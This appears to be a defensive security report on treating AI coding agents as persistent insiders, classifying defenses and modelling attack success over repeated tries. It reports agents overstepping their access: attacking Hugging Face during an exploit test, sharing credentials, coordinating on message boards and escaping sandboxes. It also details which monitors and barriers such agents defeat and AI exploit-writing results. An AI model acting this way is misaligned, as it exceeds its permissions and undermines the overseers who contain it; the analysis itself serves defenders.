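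Anthropic found a similar gap when it recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. When it replayed the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

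It is therefore fair to call many of these incidents configuration failures, but a defender still has to plan for the agent because large organizations misconfigure systems all the time. Most employees who find an unlocked system probably leave it alone, whereas an agent stuck on a task may try everything it can reach.

### Planning for an adversary without knowing its motive

Many defenses work the same way whatever the attacker's reasons. A server that blocks unauthorized requests will block both a thief and an agent looking for a missing file. Deterrence by difficulty fails when the attacker keeps trying after failures, as agents have now done on a large scale. Fortune reported in July that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, but enough succeeded for the agents to get in. AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing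 not to test its boundaries".

The same reasoning applies to copies of a model working together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, though there is no evidence that they shared a hostile plan, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Agents don't always cooperate, since each of Anthropic's incidents involved only one. But defenders no longer need to assume that agents are hostile in order to plan for cooperation between them.

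Motive matters when choosing a remedy. If agents overreach because a task is impossible, developers can repair the task, state what is off limits, or reward the agent for stopping and reporting the problem, as OpenAI now does in training. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. These remedies have limits even for agents that are only persistent. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. The remedies would do much less against a hostile model, which would already know that its actions were unwelcome. Good behavior in tests would also be weaker evidence, because such a model could wait for a better opportunity.

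A threat model should treat persistence and hostility separately. People have observed agents persisting from an inside position, at least on hard, long-running tasks. Concealed hostility remains an assumption, which a defender might make where a single failure would be intolerable and leave out elsewhere.

### What the assumption costs

Assuming the worst everywhere can be expensive. The argument that being wrong would only waste money is inadequate because it would justify any expense. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within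 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some of the expense came from cleaning up after the incident, so a company that planned ahead might spend less. OpenAI was also preparing for a more capable model, which would have required some of the work anyway.

Investigations are expensive too. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days to analyze the records of one incident.

Restrictions also interfere with useful work. Under Noyan's permission limits, the agent lacked something it needed in about a fifth of tasks. OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for solving complex problems, so an agent that gives up sooner may be safer but also less useful. Restrictions are a particular problem for testers. AISI and OpenAI removed safeguards to find out what the models could do, and would have learned less with every safeguard in place.

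Strict controls can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run on its own machines instead.

Assuming that a model is hostile can also direct attention to the wrong problem. A security team that expects a scheming model might spend its time looking for secret plans while agents continue to share credentials, work on impossible tasks and run unmonitored tests, all of which contributed to the 2026 incidents.

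Whether to treat an AI model as an attacker depends mainly on what it can reach. A billing assistant that reads a fixed set of documents and has no other tools hardly needs a defense against concealed hostility. An agent that runs code on a company's internal network for days at a time should already count as a persistent insider. Assuming that an agent is also hostile is easiest to justify when it can change the monitoring system or the training of later models, because a failure there could disable the tools for detecting the next one.

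## Sorting defenses and calculating their worth against repeated attempts

A company that decides to treat its coding agent as a persistent insider usually still has a list of defenses it bought with outside criminals in mind. Some will work as well against the agent as against anyone else, and some will do nothing. The company can sort them by asking four questions about each one:

- Would it hold if tries were free?
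- Would it hold if the attacker knew the design?
- Would it hold if the attacker had valid access?
- Would it hold if capture cost the attacker nothing?

*Friction* fails the question about free tries because it leaves an action possible and only makes it slower, more expensive or more tedious. *Concealment* depends on the attacker not knowing something about the system, such as its design. A *sanction* works through fear of punishment, so it fails against an attacker who loses nothing by being caught. A *barrier* can pass all four questions because it makes an action impossible as long as stated assumptions hold. *Detection and response* can also pass all four. The defender notices an attempt and then acts so that the attacker cannot simply try again, for example by shutting the attacker out, which works whether or not the attacker minds.

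The question about valid access has no class of its own, because a defense of any class may assume that the attacker is outside. The company should not count such a defense as protection against the agent, even if it works well against outsiders. Many defenses fail more than one question. Their class depends on how they normally protect the system, but the company should also record the other failures.

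### Ten defenses and a coding agent

In the table, the agent works in the company's internal systems with an engineer's login. Each column changes only one condition. "Yes" means the defense still protects the company as well as before.

| Defense | Free tries | Known design | Valid access | Capture costs nothing | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network perimeter, which blocks connections from the internet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Barrier, against outsiders only |
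| Login lockout after several wrong passwords | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Detection and response, against outsiders only |
| Memory-address randomization, which puts code and data in unpredictable places in memory | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Concealment |
| 30-day patch window, the company's time limit for installing a published fix | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Friction |
| Bot check, a puzzle that should be hard for programs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Friction |
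| Unpublished system names | No | No | No | Yes | Concealment |
| Alarm on unusual users | Yes, if someone acts on it | Partly | Partly | Yes, if someone acts on it | Detection and response |
| Second-person code review | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Detection and response |
| Threat of dismissal and prosecution | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sanction |
| Outbound data cap enforced beyond the agent's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barrier |

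The perimeter, the lockout and the bot check do nothing to stop the agent, because the company has given it a login and a place on the network. A lockout is a strong defense against strangers, but an attacker who already has a login never reaches the limit on failed attempts. NIST requires services to set such a limit, and it notes that very long lists of forbidden passwords add little once the limit exists, since someone guessing passwords runs out of attempts first.

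Memory-address randomization is harder to classify. It hides where things are stored in memory, so an attacker who has found a flaw that lets them overwrite memory can do little with that flaw alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a model that finds and exploits software flaws. It warns that defenses that work mainly through friction may become considerably weaker against attackers with such models, but counts address randomization among the "hard barriers". In the same tests, however, the model got past the randomization in Linux by using a second flaw that revealed the addresses. Randomization works only while the attacker doesn't know the addresses, so it is better classified as concealment. It is still much better than an unpublished name, because the addresses change whenever the machine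 restarts.

The model's starting position also mattered in those tests. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because of Linux's several layers of defense. When it started as an ordinary user on the machine itself, as coding agents often do, it produced nearly a dozen working exploits.

An installed patch is a barrier against one flaw. The 30-day wait before installation is friction, because the company is relying on attackers taking longer than that to turn the published fix into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave their model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded.

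An alarm belongs under detection and response only if the company can name the person who answers it and what that person can shut off. Similarly, a code reviewer who rejects a harmful change but lets its author submit another has detected the attempt without responding to it. Alarms that flag unusual behavior may also work poorly on a user with no stable habits, such as an agent that repairs payroll software on Monday and a search engine on Tuesday, because its work looks unusual every day.

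Only the data cap passes all four questions outright, assuming that all outgoing traffic goes through it and that the agent cannot persuade anyone to raise it. OpenAI's sandbox was also designed as a barrier, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the one service they could reach. The cap's protection also depends on the size of what is being stolen. At one gigabyte a day, a file of passwords could leave on the first day, whereas a 1,000-gigabyte AI model would take 1,000 days. A patient attacker might accept that delay, so the cap protects the model only if someone notices the steady traffic before the transfer finishes.

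### The chance of success over many tries

A defense that rarely fails can still be worth little against an attacker who tries often. If each try succeeds with chance p, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 1,000 tries and 95 percent after 3,000. Suppose code reviewers miss one harmful change in 1,000. A human insider who risks one such change a month would need 83 years to make 1,000 tries, but 100 copies of an agent submitting ten changes a day each could make them in a day. More careful reviewers might miss only one in 10,000. That would lower the chance over 1,000 tries to 9.5 percent, but the chance would still reach 63 percent after 10,000.

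Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a p this small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same formula to agents' success at ordinary tasks and notes that seeing no successes does not show that the true chance of success is zero. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries has an 82 percent chance of failing 200 times in a row.

The formula can also overstate the attacker's chances, because it assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed. It did so in tests of *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against that model, which has since been superseded. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100,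 but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Probably some test cases were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so later attempts added fewer successes.

Results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, support the same conclusion. According to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and 57.1 percent of the time when safeguards were added. They never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. A company should therefore estimate p separately for each setting where its agent works, because an average would understate the risk in the graphical interface and overstate it in the coding environment.

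### When capture ends the campaign

Attackers do not get unlimited tries if somebody notices their failures. Let d be the chance that a failed try leads to capture, and suppose that capture ends the campaign. Each try then ends in success, with chance p, in capture, with chance d(1 − p), or in an unnoticed failure that leaves the attacker free to try again. Unnoticed failures only prolong the campaign, so the chance that it eventually succeeds is

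p ÷ (p + d(1 − p))

For p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a failure leads to capture (d) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of tries before the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 10 |

The formula does not include the cost of a try, so making each try ten times more expensive changes nothing in the table unless the attacker runs out of money first. Few state services would run out after 91 tries. The result depends on how d compares with p. To limit the attacker's overall chance of success to 1 percent, a failure has to be about 100 times as likely to end in capture as a try is to succeed.

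The formula treats every success as final. That is right for stolen data, but a company might still find and remove a hidden account the day after an attacker creates it.

It is easy to overestimate d by using the rate at which an alarm goes off. Suppose the alarm sounds on 20 percent of failures, staff investigate half of those alarms, and one investigation in five shuts the attacker out. Then d is 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the attacker's chance of success is 4.8 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

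OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 also shows that noticing an attack does not necessarily stop it. The June alert contributed nothing to d because the run continued, and replacing the package service in July did not end the campaign. OpenAI says that by July 23 it had shut down all known work involving that family of models and locked away the models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 29 it shut down one more version that it had missed.

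The response to a misaligned model has to stop the model itself, or at least remove the access its copies share, because ending one agent's run does not count as capture in the formula. Against a state service, the defender has to find every foothold. If an attacker can start over after each capture, the 9.1 percent chance grows to 61 percent over ten campaigns.

### Layers that reset and layers that stay broken

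Most companies use several defenses in a row. Suppose there are five layers and an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each layer on any try. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, getting through all five takes 100,000 runs on average. If the attacker keeps its progress, it takes an average of 50 tries, ten per layer. A sixth layer of the same quality would raise the average to a million runs in the first case, but only to 60 tries in the second.

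The right calculation depends on what progress an attacker loses when an attempt fails. A stolen password still works after a failed attempt on the next layer of defense, unless somebody changes it. The company can undo some of the attacker's progress by making logins expire and regularly rebuilding machines from a clean copy, but these measures don't erase what the attacker has learned.

OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, reasoning that a group of agents must then get past all of them simultaneously. That is true only if the controls reset between attempts, erasing the agents' earlier progress. OpenAI also observes that agents "build on one another's progress", in which case they can defeat the controls one at a time.

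Slowing an attacker down can still be useful, as Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, explains. Lohn, then at RAND, distinguishes a *blockade*, in which at least one layer must stop the attacker, from a *delay* strategy. Under a delay strategy every layer may fall, as long as the defenders find and remove the attacker first. If the attacker hides its tracks, the chance of getting through m layers unnoticed is

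e^(−mt/T)

where e is about 2.718, t is the time the attacker spends on each layer and T is the average time the defenders take to discover an attacker at work. Take five layers that need ten days each and defenders who need 30 days. The attacker gets through 19 percent of the time. An agent that needs only ten hours a layer gets through 93 percent of the time. If nobody is looking, every attacker gets through eventually, however slow the layers are.

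Both strategies also suffer when layers share a weakness. The chance that two layers fail on the same input, given by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two layers and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Simply multiplying the failure rates is correct only when ρ is zero.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but they did so 5.2 percent of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Adding the second judge therefore cut the misses by half. Pairing one of the judges with a different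 kind of check, a set of fixed rules, cut them to 1.3 percent, even though the rules alone missed 13.4 percent, slightly more than a judge did.

Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and Yang warns that one who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested adaptive attacks against seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. Wherever their data allowed a comparison, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than expected from measuring each one separately. The most effective safeguard let through 3 percent of attacks of one kind and 19 percent of another. A company that tests each safeguard separately and multiplies the results should therefore expect its real protection to be worse than calculated.

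### Many attackers who learn

AI may greatly increase both the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a given target tends to stop all of them or none. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn 2025) examines what happens if AI makes each attempt different. Layered defenses work very well when an attacker who fails at any layer must start over. With ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attackers have a combined chance of about one in 1,000 of getting through, and each further layer more than doubles the number of attackers the defender can withstand.

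Lohn then let the attackers learn. In this version, a layer stays broken for the attacker who broke it. Each failed try may give the attacker away, and after a detection the defender removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer. Getting through m layers takes m(1 − p)/p failed tries on average. For the five layers above that is 45 failures, which together with the five successes makes the 50 tries. If a failed try goes unnoticed with chance u, Lohn's formula for the chance that at least one of N attackers gets through is

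1 − (1 − u^(m(1 − p)/p))^N

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Each try has a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer and a 5 percent chance of detection. By his formula, the chance of a breach is below 5 percent, and doubling the layers lowers it to about two in 100 million. Lohn concluded that small improvements in the number or quality of defenses can offset exponential growth in the number of attackers.

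These figures are too optimistic because the formula assumes every attacker fails the average number of times, 285 in the example. Some attackers are lucky and fail far fewer times, which gives the defender fewer chances to notice them. Under the capture formula, which allows for luck, an attacker has a 51 percent chance of getting past each layer undetected, and so about a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of getting past all 15. With 100,000 attackers, four or five should get through on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent.

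The defender would need 22 layers, rather than 15, to bring that chance below 5 percent. Lohn's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since each added layer still removes about half of the remaining attackers. But with 30 layers the chance is about 0.02 percent, roughly 10,000 times his figure. Few companies are likely to have even 22 independent layers between an agent and their most sensitive systems.

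### Copies that share what they learn

Lohn's model also assumes that attackers do not share what they find, because a defender might be listening. This assumption is reasonable for rival criminals but much less so for copies of one AI model. Lohn's model also leaves out the possibility that a repair made after one attack may stop others, which would help the defender.

If the copies cannot communicate, their similarity helps the defender, because they tend to fail at the same things. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair software flaws, gave each agent four tries at each of 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks every time and another 44 at least once, so at least 59.6 percent of its tries succeeded. It solved 72.8 percent of the tasks within four tries, but would have solved more than 97 percent if the tries had been independent and equally likely to succeed. Three different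 models together solved 226 tasks, while the best of them alone solved 198. Repairing software is not the same as attacking it, but the result suggests that 1,000 copies of one model may amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent attackers.

Attackers can remove some of this advantage by dividing up the work. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of their model a different file so that the copies would not keep finding the same flaw. OpenAI's agents coordinated without anyone asking them to. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board in less than a week, and hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents would sacrifice their own runs for the rest, so stopping one member of such a group does the group little harm, and the group may even learn something from it.

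Lohn's example changes drastically if the copies share their progress through the 15 layers. If the defender shuts down each copy it catches but leaves the broken layers unrepaired, the group needs about 300 tries in total and loses about 14 copies. If the defender instead repairs every layer after each capture, the group loses about 22,000 copies on average before one gets through.

A company using these formulas should therefore treat a model as one attacker with a very large number of tries if its copies can communicate. Shutting down a single copy should count as a capture only if the company also repairs what that copy broke and replaces any passwords or keys it could have passed on.

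## Judging defenses that only slow an attacker down

A persistent attacker will eventually get past a defense that only makes each attempt more expensive, unless the attacker runs out of money or someone notices. Such a defense can still be useful, depending on how much time it adds today and whether anyone will use that time to catch the attacker. Exploit mitigations, patch windows and bot checks all date from when getting past them took a person's time. In 2026, several groups measured how quickly AI models can do some of that work.

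### Exploit mitigations

An *exploit mitigation* is a feature that leaves a flaw in place but makes it harder for an attacker to use. Memory-address randomization is one example. Another prevents a computer from running instructions in memory that a program can write to, so an attacker who hides instructions in a document cannot simply run them. Browsers also confine each web page to a sandbox, so a flaw in the code handling one page does not expose the rest of the computer.

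These features delayed attacks because few people could get around them. Most criminals lacked both a skilled researcher and the time to develop an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, such a researcher used to need days or weeks to turn a single published flaw into a working exploit.

Their April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, suggests that this kind of labor has become much cheaper. In one test, models had to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. But the test ran this part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox or other protections, so it overstates the danger to somebody browsing the web. Separately, Anthropic's staff worked with the model on an attack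 that escaped a browser's sandbox and reached the operating system.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two later tests that covered more flaws. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. V8's own sandbox stayed on. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process for 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions. The second, ExploitGym, is the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Here it was run with mitigations switched off and a limit of two hours per task. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

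Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on 51 percent of the flaws in ExploitBench, with an important mitigation on, and on 17 percent in ExploitGym, with mitigations off. The tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that mitigations are useless. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, notes that ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected an attacker could use to run code. ExploitGym has no such filter, and its creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow this. The model also had several tries at each flaw in ExploitBench. Measuring how much a mitigation helps against current models would require running the same model on the same flaws with the mitigation on and off, which ExploitGym allows.

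Anthropic's figures for Linux are more relevant to a company with a coding agent. In two examples, Mythos Preview started with a known flaw and an ordinary user's access to a machine, and gained full control of it. The first exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the second took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Fixes for the flaws had been available for over a year, and both exploits needed a network permission that ordinary users lack on most hardened machines. A company could have blocked either attack outright by installing the fixes or withholding the permission. A company that relied only on mitigations would have made the attacker spend at most $2,000, which is a fifth of the budget that RAND assigns to an opportunistic professional and 0.02 percent of the budget for a standard state operation.

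Linux's layers of mitigations held up better against attacks from another machine, and Mythos Preview never succeeded in one. It did succeed against FreeBSD, another operating system, where it took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gave complete control to an attacker without a login. None of the mitigations that would normally obstruct such an attack covered that code. A company that relies on layers therefore needs to check that they cover the programs it exposes to the network.

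### Is address randomization a hard barrier?

Carlini and colleagues give address randomization and the ban on running code from writable memory as examples of "hard barriers". These are odd choices, because the same report describes exploits that got past both.

Randomization can reasonably be called a barrier rather than concealment, because its protection does not depend on being tedious to defeat. If the attacker cannot reach a flaw that reveals an address, another thousand hours of work will not help, and guessing will probably crash the machine.

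But nobody can verify that a program as large as Linux has no such flaw, and Mythos Preview repeatedly found one from an ordinary account. In one case the model did not need a memory error, because Linux disclosed, by design, an address that defeated the randomization.

The ban on running writable memory stops attackers from running instructions they have just written. But it only slows them down, because they can often get the same result by reusing instructions already in the program.

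A company can avoid much of this confusion by recording what each mitigation prevents and under what assumptions. For address randomization, the entry might read, "stops an attacker who can overwrite memory but cannot learn any addresses". Randomization is therefore more useful against a remote attacker, who can reach few of the flaws that reveal addresses, than against an agent that already runs programs on the machine. Anthropic's results fit this pattern, although they do not separate the effect of randomization from that of Linux's other defenses.

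Randomization is still worth keeping on because it adds little overhead and defeats an attacker who knows of only one flaw. It also makes successful exploits more fragile, since an exploit that needs three flaws stops working once the company fixes any one of them.

### Patch windows

Companies often wait to install a published fix because they want to test it first and avoid interrupting work. This delay was easier to tolerate when attackers also needed time to exploit the flaw.

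Suppose a company installs fixes 30 days after release and attackers need 21 days to write an exploit. The company is then exposed for nine days. If attackers need only half a day, it is exposed for 29.5 days. Installing fixes after seven days would cut this to 6.5 days, less than the original nine. ExploitBench models this situation fairly closely because it gives the AI both the flawed program and the fix.

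Faster patching works well against an opportunist who tries this week's exploit and moves on, but a persistent attacker inside the network can wait for the next published fix, and there are now many of these. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026.

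Take 1,000 fixes spread evenly over 30 days, and suppose that one in 100 concerns a flaw the attacker could use on the company's machines. That last figure is invented, and for many machines it may be far too high. On an average day, the company's position would be:

| Delay before installing a fix | Published fixes not yet installed | Usable flaws among them | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
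|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 7 days | 233 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1 day | 33 | 0.33 | 28% |

Installing fixes after one day removes most of the opportunities, but a new usable flaw still appears every three days and stays open for a day. An attacker who needs half a day to write an exploit has time to use it. Patching stops this attacker only if fixes are installed in less than half a day, and even then it doesn't protect against unpublished flaws.

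Carlini and colleagues advise companies to shorten their deadlines for installing updates, turn on automatic updates where possible and treat security fixes in borrowed code as urgent. They also want software makers to release fixes that do not require a restart, since fear of downtime is one reason companies delay installing them. But installing every update immediately is risky, because it leaves no time for others to notice a malicious one, such as the package that one of Anthropic's models published. A sensible compromise may be to install fixes from established suppliers within hours and wait longer before installing new or little-known packages.

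### Bot checks

A typical bot check asks a visitor to pick out the photographs that contain a traffic light. Attackers could always pay people to solve these puzzles, but the check put a small price on every visit, which matters to an attacker who needs many visits. If each solved puzzle costs a fifth of a cent, opening a million fake accounts costs an extra $2,000, while opening one costs only an extra fifth of a cent.

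An agent that can operate a browser can attempt the puzzle itself, so the cost of passing may fall to that of a few seconds of computing. A site's owner can measure this cost by having current agents attempt the puzzle and recording what each success costs. A low pass rate alone may be misleading, because an agent that passes one time in ten, at a tenth of a cent a try, gets through for one cent on average. Making the puzzles harder helps little, because customers have to solve them too.

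A harder bot check makes little difference to the attackers considered here. A coding agent with its own login may never encounter the check, and a state service needs to pass it only a few times and can assign a person to do so. A check at sign-up also runs only once per account, so agents that reuse accounts, as some of AISI's did, avoid it. A company may still want to keep the check to limit spam and fake sign-ups.

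### Attacks on simulated networks

An attack on a company usually takes many steps across several machines, so tests on single flaws reveal little about how much defenses slow an attacker overall. AISI measures this with simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. However, the network was weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

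AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
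| Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

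At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per successful attack, the $10,000 budget of RAND's opportunistic professional would pay for 59 successful attacks. If the company made its network ten times more expensive to attack, the price would rise to $1,680, which might deter some criminals but would make no difference to a state service. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had expected it to remain challenging for some time.

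*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several of the test's serious limits. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help from the public version.

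A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind other machines, so in effect they began with a foothold inside the network. This makes the test a worse measure of defenses against outsiders but a better one for a company worried about its own agents. Such an agent would have one advantage over the models in the test, because it has a login and they did not.

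Recent models still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. A company that tried to protect itself by making its own systems that difficult would be relying on a margin that has been shrinking quickly.

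AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a rough idea of how quickly models catch up with such defenses. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a defense that doubles the work of an attack would delay models by less than five months. The estimate is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Still, the next two leading models that AISI tested, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both did better than the trend predicted.

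### What an attack really costs

Prices such as $50 or $168 cover only the computing for a successful run, so critics can fairly object that a working attack costs much more. In Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, roughly 400 times as much, though it also produced several dozen other findings. Even then, the most serious flaw only allowed an attacker to crash machines, not to take them over.

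Attackers also need a copy of the target to practice on and someone to check that the exploit works. The exploit may have to work the first time, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Attackers may also make no profit unless they have a way to turn access into money, which Herley identified as a major cost of cybercrime. AI may make some of these requirements easier to meet. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for that flaw had depended on chance.

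This objection explains why cheap exploits need not lead to a proportional increase in crime. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. But the objection gives little reassurance about a persistent attacker. A search costing $20,000 would use 0.2 percent of a standard state operation's budget. A misaligned agent may not need a budget, because the company pays for its computing and has already given it access to the target.

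Critics also questioned whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help secure important software, so much of the increase may simply reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that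 Mythos Preview found problems better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but could not say that they were a large advance in every respect. It found the clearest improvement in writing exploits and was less certain about improvement in finding flaws. That uncertainty is not very reassuring for a company reviewing its mitigations, because mitigations are meant to obstruct attackers who have already found a flaw. The curl result is more encouraging about removing flaws, since it suggests that repeated searches can leave little for the next model to find.

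On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, but said good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used known weaknesses and widely available tools. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. For example, an attacker might find a forgotten key in minutes that would previously have gone unnoticed for years.

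This is good evidence that most companies should deal with the basics before worrying about exotic attacks, but weaker evidence about persistent insiders. The NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and a careful state service would try to go unnoticed. Stopping "nearly everything" may also be enough for a company facing thousands of opportunists, but not for one whose attacker will keep looking for the exception. Good practice also includes much more than friction. For example, removing a forgotten key is a barrier against anyone who would have used it, however patient they are.

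### When friction is still worth paying for

The NCSC also found that the AI tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Friction is more valuable against a noisy attacker, because a defense that forces an agent to try 500 ways in instead of five gives the company many more chances to notice, provided that someone is monitoring the attempts.

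Lohn's formula for delay strategies, e^(−t/T) where t is now the length of the whole attack and T is the average time that defenders take to discover it, shows how much depends on the watching. Take GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, and suppose that the company adds enough friction to double it:

| Average time to discover an attack | Attack succeeds in 15.4 hours | Attack succeeds in 30.8 hours |
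|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 94% | 88% |
| 1 day | 53% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 2.1% | 0.05% |

Doubling the length of an attack barely helps a company that takes ten days to discover it, and the company would do far better to spend the money on faster detection. For a company that discovers attacks in four hours, the same doubling cuts the attacker's chance of success about 47-fold. These figures assume that discovery stops the attack, and they cover a single attempt. An attacker with a 28 percent chance who can start over ten times will succeed about 96 percent of the time. The 15.4 hours also came from a network without active defenders, and a model trying to stay hidden would probably need longer.

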